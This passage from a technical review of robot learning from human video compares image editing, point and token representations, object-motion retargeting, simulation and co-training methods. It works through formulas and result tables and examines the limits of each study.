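The researchers tested three tasks that need two arms: stacking pots, scraping a potato off a plate into a pot, and sweeping chillies into a bowl. They ran each task in three unfamiliar scenes, with ten attempts per scene. Masquerade averaged 74%, compared with 12% for policies built on other image networks. These scores give a third of the credit for each stage of a task, so they aren't completion rates. The other policies also lacked Masquerade's continued training on human video, so the 62-point gap doesn't measure the effect of editing alone.

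Lepert and colleagues ran a more direct test in only one unfamiliar scene, keeping the training the same but using the unedited clips, and performance dropped steeply. It also dropped sharply when they kept the edits but stopped training on human video in the second stage, when the robot recordings were added. The pot-stacking score rose with the amount of edited video used in that stage, from 2% with none to 26% with a tenth, 47% with half and 68% with all of it. These gains came even though many of the edits were visibly wrong. Without depth information, the renderer sometimes drew the robot in front of objects that should have hidden it.

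In *EmbodiSwap for Zero-Shot Robot Imitation Learning*, Dessalene, Mantripragada and colleagues (2025) also start from existing egocentric video but use no robot recordings. They estimate depth from the images to determine whether the robot or the scene is nearer at each pixel. They build their policy on V-JEPA, a network already trained to predict missing parts of human action videos. The policy predicts the gripper's next movement from one image and learns each action, such as opening or pouring, separately.

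The EmbodiSwap paper compares its method with two versions of π0, a vision-language-action model trained on large amounts of robot data. One version learned from 30 robot demonstrations per action, and the other from the same edited videos as EmbodiSwap.

| Action | π0, 30 robot demonstrations | π0, edited videos | EmbodiSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6/20 | 18/20 | 19/20 |
| Close | 4/20 | 3/20 | 17/20 |
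| Pour | 2/15 | 1/15 | 10/15 |
| Place | 2/15 | 0/15 | 10/15 |
| Cut | 1/15 | 0/15 | 14/15 |
| All | 15/85 | 24/85 | 70/85 |

The last two columns come from the same videos, so much of EmbodiSwap's advantage must come from its network and training method. Dessalene and colleagues didn't test unedited videos, so the contribution of the editing is unknown. They found that drawing a rendered robot over the real one at run time barely changed the policy's predictions. The training clips start after the person has grasped the object, and the test movements also start from a grasp, so the 82% overall success rate measures what the robot does with an object it is already holding.

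Researchers also edit in the opposite direction, making robot recordings look human to create training pairs.

### Generating the robot's video

In the editing methods, a renderer draws the gripper wherever the retargeting formula places it. *Human2Robot* (2025) instead trains a video model to predict a robot video from a human video. Its dataset contains 2,600 paired episodes, in which both videos show the same movements at the same times because a person was steering the robot through a virtual-reality system during filming. A separate decoder then produces actions from the model's internal representation of the robot's motion.

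A person can specify a task for the trained system with a single clip of a human doing it. The project reports that this also works for new object positions, new objects and some new types of task.

Synchronised recordings have an advantage over edited ones because a real robot performed every movement in the training set, so any successful grasp in the data is one the gripper could hold. But collecting 2,600 episodes takes a robot and someone to steer it, and kitchen videos from the internet have no robot counterpart. A predicted video of an unfamiliar object may also be physically impossible, since the model learned from pictures rather than from the laws of mechanics.

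### Replacing the picture with positions

Another approach drops the appearance of the hand and the gripper. *Point Policy* (Haldar and Pinto, 2025) represents the scene as a small set of 3D points. Some lie on the objects that matter for the task, and others mark the hand or gripper, with the tips of the thumb and index finger corresponding to the two jaws. The policy takes these points as input and predicts where the hand points will go next. Because each point is just three coordinates, the policy never receives the visual differences between skin and metal.

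*Dexterous Point Policy* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) represents a five-fingered hand with six points, the wrist and the fingertips, because two points can't describe it. A vision-language model identifies the relevant objects from the instruction, another program outlines them in the image, and depth measurements turn 128 pixels from each outline into 3D points. The policy predicts the six hand points 16 steps ahead, one step at a time, and inverse kinematics converts them into joint angles. The policy trains first on about a million clips of everyday human activity, then on 100 human demonstrations for each task or object.

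Like the video, the points don't show how hard a hand is gripping. To provide some of this information, a person labels which fingertips are touching the object in each frame. This takes about ten seconds per demonstration. The policy learns to predict these labels along with the positions. When it predicts a touch, the controller gradually bends that finger a little further than the points require, so that it presses on the object.

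The robot succeeded in 75.0% of attempts over eight tasks, with 24 attempts per task, without any robot demonstrations. It did best at picking up a bottle and putting it in a container (95.8%). It grasped a brush and swept debris to a target in 62.5% of attempts, and aimed and fired a spray bottle in 41.7%. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the failures to imprecise movement and too little contact force.

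They also adapted Point Policy to the six-point hand and measured a 3.7% success rate. They credit the 71.3-point improvement to contact prediction, but their version of Point Policy also lacked the earlier training on everyday clips and the step-by-step prediction. On the pick-and-place tasks, removing step-by-step prediction alone lowered success from 81.7% to 37.5%, and removing the earlier training lowered it to 67.5%. They didn't remove contact prediction alone, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

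Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HumanEgo*, record positions relative to the objects. They treat each hand and each object as an entity and describe entity $k$ with a short list, called a token:

$$\text{token}_k = \left(\tau,\ {}^{C}T_{k},\ {}^{k}T_{\text{left}},\ {}^{k}T_{\text{right}},\ g\right)$$

Here $\tau$ specifies whether the entity is a hand or an object, and ${}^{C}T_k$ is its position and orientation in the camera's coordinates. The next two entries give the poses of the left and right hands relative to the entity. The last entry, $g$, specifies whether a hand is open or closed and has a placeholder value for objects. The brush's token contains the hand's distance, direction and angle relative to the handle.

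The relative poses don't depend on where the camera is. Moving the camera multiplies every pose measured from it by the same matrix $G$, and $G$ cancels:

$$(G\,{}^{C}T_{k})^{-1}\,(G\,{}^{C}T_{\text{hand}}) = ({}^{C}T_{k})^{-1}\,{}^{C}T_{\text{hand}} = {}^{k}T_{\text{hand}}$$

The entry ${}^{C}T_k$ still changes with the camera, so the policy needs training videos from varied viewpoints. HumanEgo also gives the policy an image with the arm painted out and a simple gripper and object points drawn in.

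### Geometry against appearance

The researchers tested HumanEgo on four tasks: putting a croissant on a plate, rearranging three nested cups, watering flowers with a pull-out spray head, and turning a crank three times. They trained it on 30 minutes of human video per task, about 45 demonstrations, recorded with camera glasses. The robot's average success rate was 92.5%, with 40 attempts per task. Five other methods that learn from human video alone averaged between 1.9% and 45.0% with the same amount of video: EgoZero and Point Policy, which use points; ZeroMimic and Track2Act, which need a picture of the goal; and SPOT, which follows the object's pose. A standard policy trained on 30 minutes of people steering the robot reached 51.2%.

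Wang and colleagues reimplemented all five competing methods and gave them the same hand and object tracking. That makes the comparison more even, but the results may differ from what the original programs would achieve. None of the five edits the video to turn the human into a robot, as Phantom and Masquerade do, so the comparison doesn't test that approach.

A second experiment comes closer. The researchers took the flower-watering task and varied what the policy received.

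| Input to the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Unedited human images | 7.5% |
| Images with the arm removed and keypoints drawn in | 20% |
| Robot images, with no visual mismatch | 32.5% |
| Tokens without a separate image | 75% |
| Unedited human images and tokens | 85% |
| Edited images and tokens (HumanEgo) | 95% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the key to crossing the embodiment gap is an explicit spatial representation, not visual fidelity alone. The table supports this conclusion for this task. The robot still failed two times out of three when the images had no mismatch, while adding tokens to unedited images raised success from 7.5% to 85%. They argue that an ordinary image shows appearance but not the 3D relations that manipulation depends on. The policy has to infer those relations from the pixels, and 45 demonstrations may not be enough to learn how.

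Phantom is the main evidence against a general version of this claim. Its policies receive only images, and they stacked cups and tied a knot in well over half of their attempts. The images may have been enough because the policies learned from 250 to 350 demonstrations per task instead of 45. The flower-watering task may also be unusually hard from images, since one arm has to hold the spray head a few centimetres above the pot while the other opens the valve. Comparing the two approaches on the same task with the same number of videos would settle much of the disagreement, but nobody has done this yet.

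Explicit 3D positions don't guarantee success either. The two point-based methods scored lowest of the five, and their grippers tended to arrive slightly to one side of the object. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of absolute coordinates, which don't directly give the hand's position relative to each object.

The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. In Phantom, a crude background reduced performance only slightly as long as the image contained a robot in the right pose. A drawn gripper shows where the end effector is, which way it points and how far it is open, which a red line shows poorly or not at all. Editing may therefore help partly by adding spatial information to the image. This would also fit HumanEgo's results, but neither group tested it directly.

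The choice between these methods may depend on what footage is available. HumanEgo's camera glasses have two side cameras that measure the hand's position, including its depth. When Wang and colleagues replaced this tracking with WiLoR, which uses a single colour image, success on the croissant task fell from 95% to 45%. It fell to 32.5% with HaMeR and to zero with the simpler MediaPipe. Depth estimates from a single image were off by 5 to 11 cm, and this error carried over into the tokens. Most existing video comes from a single ordinary camera. Masquerade can learn from such video because it predicts only where the gripper will appear in the image, though it then needs robot recordings to supply the actions.

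### Grasps that work only in the picture

The woman in the sweeping video holds the brush with three fingers around the handle and its end braced against her palm. An editing program removes her hand and draws two flat jaws pinching the handle near where her thumb was. The brush still stays level as it crosses the floor, because her palm was steadying it during filming. A real gripper holding it this way might let the brush swing downwards as soon as the bristles drag. The renderer draws the robot without calculating whether its grip could support the object, so even a flawless image can show a grasp that wouldn't hold, and better rendering would only make the mistake harder to spot.

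A policy trained on such a video learns to put the gripper in that pose and start sweeping. In *Masquerade*, Lepert and colleagues acknowledge that their retargeting can't handle all the grasps people use in everyday video. Phantom's videos avoid much of this problem because they show only pinch grasps. In each of those videos, the researchers also set the narrowest fifth of the finger openings to fully closed so that the gripper would hold more firmly.

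Using points or tokens doesn't solve this. Once a hand closes on an object, HumanEgo stops measuring the object's pose and assumes that it moves rigidly with the hand. It makes the same assumption for the gripper at run time, so if the croissant slips out, the token still places it between the jaws. Dexterous Point Policy predicts fingertip positions from human motion, but the robot's joints can't follow some of the resulting paths.

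Detecting a bad grasp requires information about what the gripper can hold. This information can come from a physics simulator, as in the previous section, or from recordings of a real robot. Masquerade uses 50 robot recordings per task, which give the policy examples of grasps that the gripper has carried out.

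## Specifying the task by how objects move

If a robot copies a woman's grip from a video of her using a brush, its grasp may not hold. But she gripped the brush only to move it. If the task is to move an object in a certain way, the robot can extract the object's motion from the video, ignore the hand, and choose a grasp and arm path that suit its own body.

Yin, Yang and Abbeel (2025) argue in *Object-centric 3D Motion Field for Robot Learning from Human Videos* that a robot should learn from a video how each object has to move, and that it matters little how the robot produces that movement. There is no good way to retarget the motion of five fingers to a gripper with two jaws, but the brush can cross the floor in the same way whether a person or a robot holds it. In terms of motion, outcome and purpose, this approach specifies the outcome in detail, because it includes the object's path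 as well as its final position.

### Calculating the gripper's path

Let $T_{\text{obj}}(t)$ be the object's position and orientation in the robot's workspace at time $t$, and $T_{\text{grip}}(t)$ the gripper's. The robot grasps the object at time 0. If the object is rigid and the grasp is firm, the gripper's pose relative to the object never changes:

$$T_{\text{obj}}(t)^{-1}\,T_{\text{grip}}(t) = T_{\text{obj}}(0)^{-1}\,T_{\text{grip}}(0)$$

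Multiplying both sides by $T_{\text{obj}}(t)$ gives the path the gripper has to follow:

$$T_{\text{grip}}(t) = T_{\text{obj}}(t)\,T_{\text{obj}}(0)^{-1}\,T_{\text{grip}}(0)$$

The person's hand doesn't appear anywhere in this formula.

As an example, take a mug on a table, viewed from above, with positions in metres. In the video it moves from (0.40, 0.10) to (0.40, −0.20) and turns 90 degrees anticlockwise. The robot's gripper starts at (0.40, 0.16), so its offset from the mug is (0, 0.06). A 90-degree anticlockwise turn changes $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$, which makes the offset (−0.06, 0). The gripper must therefore end at

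$$(0.40,\,-0.20) + (-0.06,\,0) = (0.34,\,-0.20)$$

and must itself have turned 90 degrees. If it had only moved 30 cm in the same direction as the mug, it would have stopped at (0.40, −0.14), which is 8.5 cm from the right place.

The robot could also hold the mug on the opposite side, starting at (0.40, 0.04). The same calculation then puts the gripper at (0.46, −0.20). The mug moves the same way in both cases, so if a wall blocks one side, the robot can use the other. It has to choose before picking up the mug, because a grasp that is easy to reach at the start may require an impossible arm pose halfway along the path.

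### Ways to record the motion

Researchers have recorded object motion in several forms, which differ in what the robot needs when it acts.

| Form | What it records | What the robot needs at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Object pose | Position and orientation of each object | A 3D model and a pose tracker, unless a policy has learned to act from images |
| Image tracks | Paths of points on the object across the picture | Depth for the first image, and sometimes live tracking of the points |
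| 3D motion field | Depth and next 3D movement of every visible point on the object | A calibrated depth camera and the object's outline in each image |
| Relation | Pose of one object relative to another | The positions of both objects in the new scene |

An object's pose can be used directly in the formula, but measuring it usually requires a 3D scan of that particular object. Image tracks don't need a scan. In *Track2Act*, Bharadhwaj, Mottaghi and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 400,000 short clips of people and robots handling objects. Given a picture of the scene and a picture of the desired result, the network predicts how points in the first picture will move. At run time, the person supplies a goal picture instead of a video of the task.

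To convert these flat paths into 3D motion, the software looks for the rigid movement $T_t$ that best explains all of them together. In simplified form,

$$T_t = \arg\min_{T} \sum_i \lVert \text{proj}(K\,T\,P_i) - (x_t^i, y_t^i) \rVert$$

where $P_i$ is a point's 3D position in the first image, $K$ describes the camera's optics, proj gives the pixel where the moved point would appear, and $(x_t^i, y_t^i)$ is the pixel the network predicted. One point's path across a picture leaves its distance from the camera unknown. Many points on a rigid object have to share the same movement, though, and this constrains the distance too. The robot moves its gripper to the centre of the points, closes it, and applies each $T_t$ to the gripper.

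The researchers tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in kitchens, offices and living rooms. They also trained a second version, using about 400 recordings of a person steering the robot, to predict a small correction to the calculated gripper pose at each moment. The last column below shows the scores of an ordinary policy trained on the same recordings without the object motion. Each score covers 20 attempts.

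| Test | Calculation alone | Calculation with learned corrections | Robot recordings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and scenes, new arrangement | 35% | 70% | 60% |
| New example of a familiar kind of object | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| New combination of activity and object | 30% | 55% | 0% |
| New kind of object or activity, new scene | 25% | 40% | 0% |

The calculation alone works about equally badly everywhere, as one might expect, since it uses no robot recordings. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that it failed mainly because the robot grasped objects in the wrong place and couldn't recover from mistakes. The ordinary policy does well only in situations its recordings cover. Combining the two works much better, which suggests that object motion transfers to new tasks and that the robot needs its own experience of making contact with objects.

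### Learning the conversion instead of calculating it

*Flow as the Cross-Domain Manipulation Interface* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents Im2Flow2Act, a system that also uses image tracks but replaces the rigid calculation with a learned policy. A person can request a task with one video, from which a tracker extracts the paths of points on the object, or with a written instruction, from which a video-generation network trained on human demonstrations predicts the paths.

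The policy that turns these paths into actions trains only in simulation. A simulated arm makes scripted random movements with rigid objects, drawers and cloth, and the policy learns which actions produce which object motions. While the real robot acts, a tracker follows the same points in real time. An alignment module compares their current positions with the complete paths to estimate how much of the motion remains.

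Given one human video, the real robot succeeded in 95% of attempts at picking up and placing an object, 80% at pouring, 90% at opening a drawer and 70% at folding a cloth. Written instructions gave almost the same results. Without the alignment module, the success rate for pouring fell to zero because the cup made random turns like those in the training data.

A test in simulation supports discarding the demonstrator's body. Xu and colleagues replaced the points on the object with points spread evenly over the image, some of which followed the demonstrator (a sphere). Average success over the four tasks fell from 95% to 34%.

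They also tried the direct calculation, giving it the correct 3D motion and the best grasp. It scored 70% on pick-and-place, 50% on pouring, 30% on the drawer and zero on cloth. These numbers need some caution because the paper lists the same four scores for simulation and for the real robot, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But the failures it describes are physically plausible. A drawer slides only along its rails, so a small error in the estimated direction makes the arm push against them. The real arm could not yield to such forces and often triggered its emergency stop.

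Image tracks are weakest along the camera's line of sight. Im2Flow2Act's pouring often failed because the robot misjudged this distance, and the method struggles with rotations such as turning a screw, which tilt points towards or away from the camera. Yin and colleagues calculate how severe the problem is. For a point at distance $Z$ from the camera and $X$ to the side of its central axis, with focal length $f$ in pixels, an error of $\Delta x$ pixels produces a depth error of about

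$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{Z^2}{fX}\,\Delta x$$

For a point half a metre from the camera and 3 cm off the optical axis, with a focal length of 600 pixels, a one-pixel error causes 14 mm of false movement in depth but only 0.8 mm sideways.

Yin and colleagues therefore require a depth camera for the human videos as well as for the robot. Depth readings of moving objects are often missing or wrong, so the researchers trained a network to correct them, using eight million simulated examples with artificial noise. The network takes noisy depth and noisy point tracks and outputs a 3D motion field, an image that contains the depth and next movement of every visible point on the object. This reduced the motion error by more than half compared with using the raw depth.

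A second network learns from 80 to 125 human videos per task to predict the motion field, using images with everything except the relevant objects removed. Each point then has a current position $p_i$ and a predicted next position $q_i$. The software finds the rotation $R$ and translation $\mathbf{t}$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert R\,p_i + \mathbf{t} - q_i \rVert^2$$

and moves the gripper accordingly. It repeats this about ten times a second, so the robot can correct its course.

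Success averaged about 55% over five tasks, which included tightening a nut with a wrench and inserting an object into a slot with 2.5 mm of tolerance. An earlier method based on raw depth succeeded roughly 10% of the time or less. The researchers restarted any trial in which the robot grasped the object badly or the software outlined it wrongly, so these percentages leave out those failures.

One of their experiments shows that the embodiment gap remains even when the input contains only the object. Success on the precise tasks was 35% when they randomly hid parts of the object during training, and 5% when they didn't. They attribute the drop to a gripper covering different parts of the object than a hand does, which changes the shape of the part that remains visible.

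### Moving relative to another object

None of these forms settles where the motion should end if the scene has changed. Suppose the person in the mug example was putting the mug on a saucer at (0.40, −0.20). If the robot's saucer is at (0.55, −0.10), reproducing the mug's original path puts the mug on the bare table. The robot can instead record the mug's pose relative to the saucer:

$$T_{\text{rel}}(t) = T_{\text{saucer}}(t)^{-1}\,T_{\text{mug}}(t)$$

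If the saucer has moved without turning, the mug now has to end at (0.55, −0.10) and the gripper at (0.49, −0.10). The designer still has to choose the reference object, because the original destination would be correct if it were defined relative to the edge of the table.

ORION and OKAMI, two systems from 2024, learn from a single human video by using relations with objects. ORION organises the video as a graph of objects, and OKAMI produces movements for a humanoid robot. *X-SIM* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) groups them among methods that use pretrained vision models to construct hand paths relative to objects. Such a path adapts if an object such as a saucer is moved, but the robot's end effector still has to follow the human hand's path relative to the object, so the approach keeps some of the limits of retargeting.

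### Rebuilding the scene in simulation

Dan and colleagues' system, X-Sim, discards the path of the person's hand. A simulated robot learns by trial and error to make the objects move as they did in the video.

The researchers first scan the objects and the room. They then film one or more demonstrations with a depth camera, and a tracker fits the scanned models to the video to recover each object's pose in every frame. The scans and poses go into a simulator, where a policy practises by reinforcement learning. Its reward has the form

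$$r = r_{\text{approach}} + r_{\text{goal}}, \qquad r_{\text{goal}} \propto -d_{\text{pos}} - d_{\text{rot}}$$

Here $d_{\text{pos}}$ and $d_{\text{rot}}$ are the distance and angle between the objects' current poses and the next poses from the video. Once the objects reach those poses, the following set becomes the goal. The first term only encourages the robot to approach the objects. REGRIND's reward also depended mainly on object motion, but its policy, unlike X-Sim's, started from a retargeted hand path.

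This policy relies on exact object positions, which only the simulator can provide. Dan and colleagues therefore run it many times with different starting positions, lighting and camera angles, and keep the successful runs. They use these runs to train a second policy that controls the real robot from ordinary colour images, and no one has to steer a robot at any stage.

X-Sim doesn't depend on the firm-grasp formula because its first policy discovers its own contacts. In one of its five real-world tasks, the robot arranges a letter by pushing and turning it without picking it up. In the others, it puts a mustard bottle, a toy corn cob and a shoe in their places, and inserts a mug. Each method made ten attempts per task, and each stage of an attempt, such as approaching, grasping or placing, earned a third of the credit. Dan and colleagues report that X-Sim improved this progress score by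 an average of 30% over methods that track the hand or transfer from simulation.

Two hand-based methods served as comparisons. One replays the hand's path relative to the object. It did well in the kitchen tasks, where people and robots move similarly, but broke down in the tabletop tasks, where the robot couldn't follow the person's movements. This is what one would expect if the argument for object motion is right. The other method trains on videos with the hand blacked out and rarely got past approaching the object. It is a weaker comparison than it may appear, because it doesn't draw a robot into the image, the step that seemed to matter most in Phantom.

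On the letter task, X-Sim scored 83.3% with images as input. A similar method that tracked object poses while the real robot was acting scored 43.3%. Object poses worked well for defining the reward, when software could process the video in advance, but small tracking errors during execution put the policy in situations it hadn't practised.

For the mustard task with a wide range of starting positions, one minute of human video gave 90% success, compared with 70% for ten minutes of robot demonstrations. At the stated recording times, this means three videos were compared with ten demonstrations. The minute doesn't include time spent on the scans or on practice in simulation.

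The system can also learn from the real robot's attempts, including failed ones. The researchers replay ten attempts in simulation and train the image network to treat each real frame and its simulated counterpart alike. This added 8 percentage points on average and 13 on mug insertion, the hardest task.

X-Sim can't yet use an arbitrary internet video, because the scene and its objects aren't available to scan. It also handles only rigid objects and uses the simulator's default mass and friction, so a motion practised in simulation may need a different force in reality.

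### Taking only sub-goals from the person

*GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner et al., 2026) takes less from the human video and relies more on robot data. It divides a task into phases and uses the video only to learn where the end effector should be when each phase ends. With a towel, the end effector might end one phase at a corner, ready to grasp, and the next at the opposite corner, ready to let go. GHOST doesn't extract the object's motion, which helps with cloth because cloth has no single pose.

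The system describes each sub-goal with four 3D points. They mark a person's palm, thumb tip, index fingertip and the centre of the grasp, or the corresponding places on a gripper. A high-level policy learns from both human and robot recordings to predict the next four points from depth-camera images and an instruction. The software marks the predicted points in the robot's camera images. A low-level policy, trained only on robot recordings, then produces the actions to reach them. The high-level policy also trains on frames of the hand moving towards a sub-goal, but it learns to predict only the pose at the sub-goal.

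The table compares GHOST with an ordinary policy trained on the same robot recordings, with 30 attempts per task. In the last two tasks, the combination or garment appeared only in the human videos.

| Task | Ordinary policy | GHOST, robot data only | GHOST with human videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate on table | 80.0% | 83.3% | 98.3% |
| Hammering a pin | 16.7% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Folding a familiar onesie | 10.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
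| Mug on table | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| Folding a new onesie | 10.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% |

Dividing the policy in two, without any human video, produced most of the improvement on the last two tasks. Adding the videos raised success by another 8 and 13 points, which is within the statistical uncertainty of 13 to 17 points on each score. Scores rose on all five tasks, so the videos probably help, but 30 attempts are too few to establish by how much.

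Folding a towel was harder, since the robot recordings contained only onesies and shirts. GHOST succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, against 16.7% for MimicPlay, an earlier method that learns a hidden plan from hand paths. Krishna and colleagues then replaced the human towel videos with 25 recordings of a robot folding towels, which they used only for the high-level policy. Success rose from 40% to 90%, although the low-level policy had never trained on a towel.

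The robot could therefore fold a towel if it had good sub-goals, but it wasn't reliably getting them from the human videos. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to the difference between human and robot images. That is plausible, but the robot recordings also replaced estimated hand poses with exact gripper poses, so part of the 50-point gain may come from more accurate poses.

### When the robot can't rely on its grasp

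Yin and colleagues state that they assume a reliable way to grasp and release objects. This is reasonable for a wooden block, but a firm grasp on a tool can still be the wrong one. A robot that holds a hammer by its head may satisfy the rigid-object formula for the whole swing even though its gripper is between the hammer and the nail. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that tools should be held by their handles, and that robots will eventually need to learn contacts as well as object motion. Discarding the human hand from the demonstration also discards this contact information. The contact regions that Han and colleagues predict from human grasps could restore it without restoring the finger motion.

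A firm grasp can also loosen, as with the croissant in HumanEgo. If the mug rotates 10 degrees in the jaws, the robot puts it down 10 degrees off unless it keeps measuring the mug's orientation and corrects for the slip.

### Cloth and liquids

A towel changes shape as it moves, so there is no single $T_{\text{obj}}(t)$ to put in the formula. Yin and colleagues suggest using only the motion close to the contact point. Lee, Abou-Chakra and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fabric Manipulation in the Real World with Human Videos*, had already reduced cloth folding to pairs of points, one where the person pinched the cloth and one where she let go.

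The software detects a pinch when the thumb and index finger come together and a release when they separate. A network learned from ten demonstrations, with five more for checking, to predict the release point for any possible pinch point. The robot picks up and releases the cloth at the pair of points with the highest score, looks at the cloth again and repeats. Starting from a crumpled square, it smoothed and folded the cloth correctly in 13 of 15 runs. A network that predicted the two points separately succeeded in two runs. It often failed because it chose a good corner to pick up but the wrong corner to fold it to.

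The pick and release points don't specify how many layers to pick up, which determines whether the robot smooths a folded cloth or folds it further. Lee and colleagues wrote a rule for this by hand. The gripper opens wider near the edge of the cloth or when the release point lies on the cloth, and otherwise pinches only the top layer.

With liquids, cameras usually track the container, but the container's motion alone doesn't determine where the liquid goes. A straight-sided cup 10 cm tall with a radius of 4 cm starts to pour at a tilt of about 27 degrees when filled to 8 cm, but at 45 degrees when filled to 6 cm. A robot that copies a 40-degree tilt from a video of the fuller cup therefore pours nothing from the other one. Im2Flow2Act's 80% success rate at pouring is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the robot could pour a particular amount.

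### Force without much movement

Wiping a table is difficult for this approach because the sponge's pressure is harder to see than its path. Suppose the arm and sponge together behave like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. A 2 mm error in the path's height then changes the force on the table by 4 newtons, and if the path is too high, that may leave no force at all. Yin and colleagues suspect that camera calibration alone leaves an error of 1 to 2 mm in their system. In their wrench task, the arm sometimes pushed too hard against the base.

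Pressing is even harder to specify by object motion. When a person holds a lid down while glue dries, the lid doesn't move, so $T_{\text{obj}}(t)$ equals $T_{\text{obj}}(0)$ throughout. The formula therefore keeps the gripper where it started, and a robot that rests on the lid without pushing gets a perfect score for object motion. Such tasks need a force target from a sensor, a simulation or the person giving the instruction.

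### Hidden objects and accidental movements

The hand that the method is meant to ignore often blocks the view of the object. Yin and colleagues discard every stretch of video in which an object is completely hidden. The robot could still move a coin across a table by planning its own path between the first and last positions, but turning a key in a lock depends on the motion that was hidden. Zheng and colleagues note that explicit targets such as trajectories and poses are easier to inspect, but that errors in perception can dominate the robot's performance. A person could check a predicted path before the robot moves and reject one that jumps when a hand passes in front of the object, but a smooth path that is wrong would be harder to catch.

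Even perfect tracking records things the person didn't mean to do. Suppose her sleeve pushes the saucer 3 cm as she reaches for the mug. If X-Sim is tracking both objects, its reward is highest when the robot pushes the saucer too. Track2Act assumes that only one object moves, so a goal picture with both objects displaced would produce two groups of moving points that no single rigid motion can explain.

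The path of the right object can also include movements that aren't part of the task. If the woman swings the mug around a vase, a robot that follows the mug's path makes the same detour on an empty table. Keeping only the final position would remove the detour, but it would also remove the tilt from pouring and the turns from tightening a nut. The robot can't tell from the object's motion alone which parts of the motion were necessary, so it needs other evidence of what she intended.

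## Training one policy on human and robot data together

Retargeting, image editing and object tracking all require a designer to decide beforehand what the robot should take from a video. Co-training leaves more of that decision to the network. Researchers label human videos with the estimated motion of the hands, add recordings in which someone steered a robot, and train one policy on everything. The person counts as one more robot body. Pace, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *X-Diffusion*, write the basic objective as

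$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s_t, A_t)\,\sim\, D_R \cup D_H}\left[\ell\left(\pi_\theta(s_t), A_t\right)\right]$$

where $D_R$ contains the robot recordings and $D_H$ the human ones, $s_t$ is what the policy observes, $A_t$ is the next several actions, and $\ell$ is the error in predicting them.

Suppose the robot recordings show a gripper picking up brushes and other tools, and only the human videos show sweeping. If the network treats a hand holding a brush and a gripper holding a brush as similar situations, the robot may be able to sweep. But the training objective doesn't require this. Because the picture shows which body is acting, the network can reach a low error by learning to sweep with hands and to pick things up with grippers. Conversely, a network that treats the two bodies as interchangeable may command a movement that only a human wrist can make.

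### Tasks that appear only in the human videos

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the RSS robotics conference in 2026, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence studied when a network connects human and robot data by itself. Their starting model, π0.5, was a successor to π0 and had already learned from a large and varied collection of robot recordings.

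For the human data, people wore a phone on their heads and a small camera on each wrist, and repeated each task for three to five hours. Software reconstructed the head's movement and 17 points on each hand. The palm, middle finger and ring finger defined a pose $T(t)$ for the hand, which stands in for the end effector's pose. Each action is a future pose relative to the current one:

$$a_i = T(t)^{-1}\,T(t+i)$$

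The researchers estimated the movement of the robot's wheeled base from the head camera. They left out the gripper's opening because it is hard to judge how open a hand is while it holds something. The policy therefore learned when to open and close the gripper only from robot data. Annotators also described each short step in words, such as "pick up the spice bottle", and the policy learned to predict these descriptions as well as the actions.

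Kareer and colleagues say their recipe uses no explicit alignment. They didn't edit the images, pair the videos with robot recordings frame by frame, or add a training term to make the two kinds of data look alike. But the way they collected the data still provided some alignment. Demonstrators wore wrist cameras that mimicked the robot's. Reviewers checked that demonstrators followed the prescribed strategy and kept both hands in view, and rejected about a tenth of the episodes. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the recipe would work with ordinary internet video.

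Each training set was half human video and half recordings of the most similar robot task.

| Task | In the robot data | Only in the human videos | Robot data only | With human videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | Tidying spices in other homes | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | Tidying dressers in other homes | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Trash and dishes | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
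| Eggs | Packing eggs into cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice and dresser figures are completion rates, the table figure is a score for correctly placed objects, and the egg figure is sorting accuracy. With 20 to 40 attempts per experiment, the spice result is well outside what chance would produce, while the dresser result is less certain.

In the egg task, none of the robot recordings showed sorting, and a robot trained without the human videos put eggs into cartons more or less at random. Adding the human videos led it to place four more eggs correctly on average. In another test, the robot had to sort tools into a toolbox and latch the lid. The robot data contained the individual movements, but only the human videos showed them combined, and adding those videos raised task performance by 59 percentage points.

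The human videos helped the robot both choose the next step and carry it out. On the spice and dresser tasks, the researchers trained one part of the system with human videos and the other without. When only the part that predicts written steps used them, the robot responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by reaching for bottles already on the tray. When only the part that produces actions used them, the system kept predicting that step long after the robot had picked up the bottle. Training both parts with human videos worked best.

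Kareer and colleagues also sorted the robot's errors into reasoning errors, where it attempted the wrong step or put something in the wrong place, and dexterity errors, where it attempted the right thing but fumbled.

| Task | Reasoning errors: robot data only | Reasoning errors: with human videos | Dexterity errors: robot data only | Dexterity errors: with human videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a table | 39% | 13% | 61% | 65% |
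| Spice rack | 39% | 6% | 29% | 23% |
| Dresser | 62% | 23% | 12% | 26% |
| Eggs | 52% | 50% | 43% | 15% |

On the first three tasks, the videos mostly taught the robot what to do. Dexterity errors on the dresser task even rose, perhaps because the robot now got far enough into the task to make them. On the egg task, by contrast, the robot handled the eggs more carefully, but its reasoning errors barely fell even though sorting accuracy rose by 21 points. This may be because a single misplaced egg out of twelve counts as an error for the whole attempt.

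### Why the earlier robot training matters

The researchers repeated the comparison from six starting points. One was a vision-language model with no robot training. Four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks recorded on the target type of robot, and the last had also trained on recordings from many other robots. From each starting point, they trained one policy with human videos and one without.

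The human videos didn't help at 0% and 25%. On the dresser task, they didn't help at levels up to 50% and may have done harm. At 75% and 100% they helped considerably, and adding the other robots increased the benefit.

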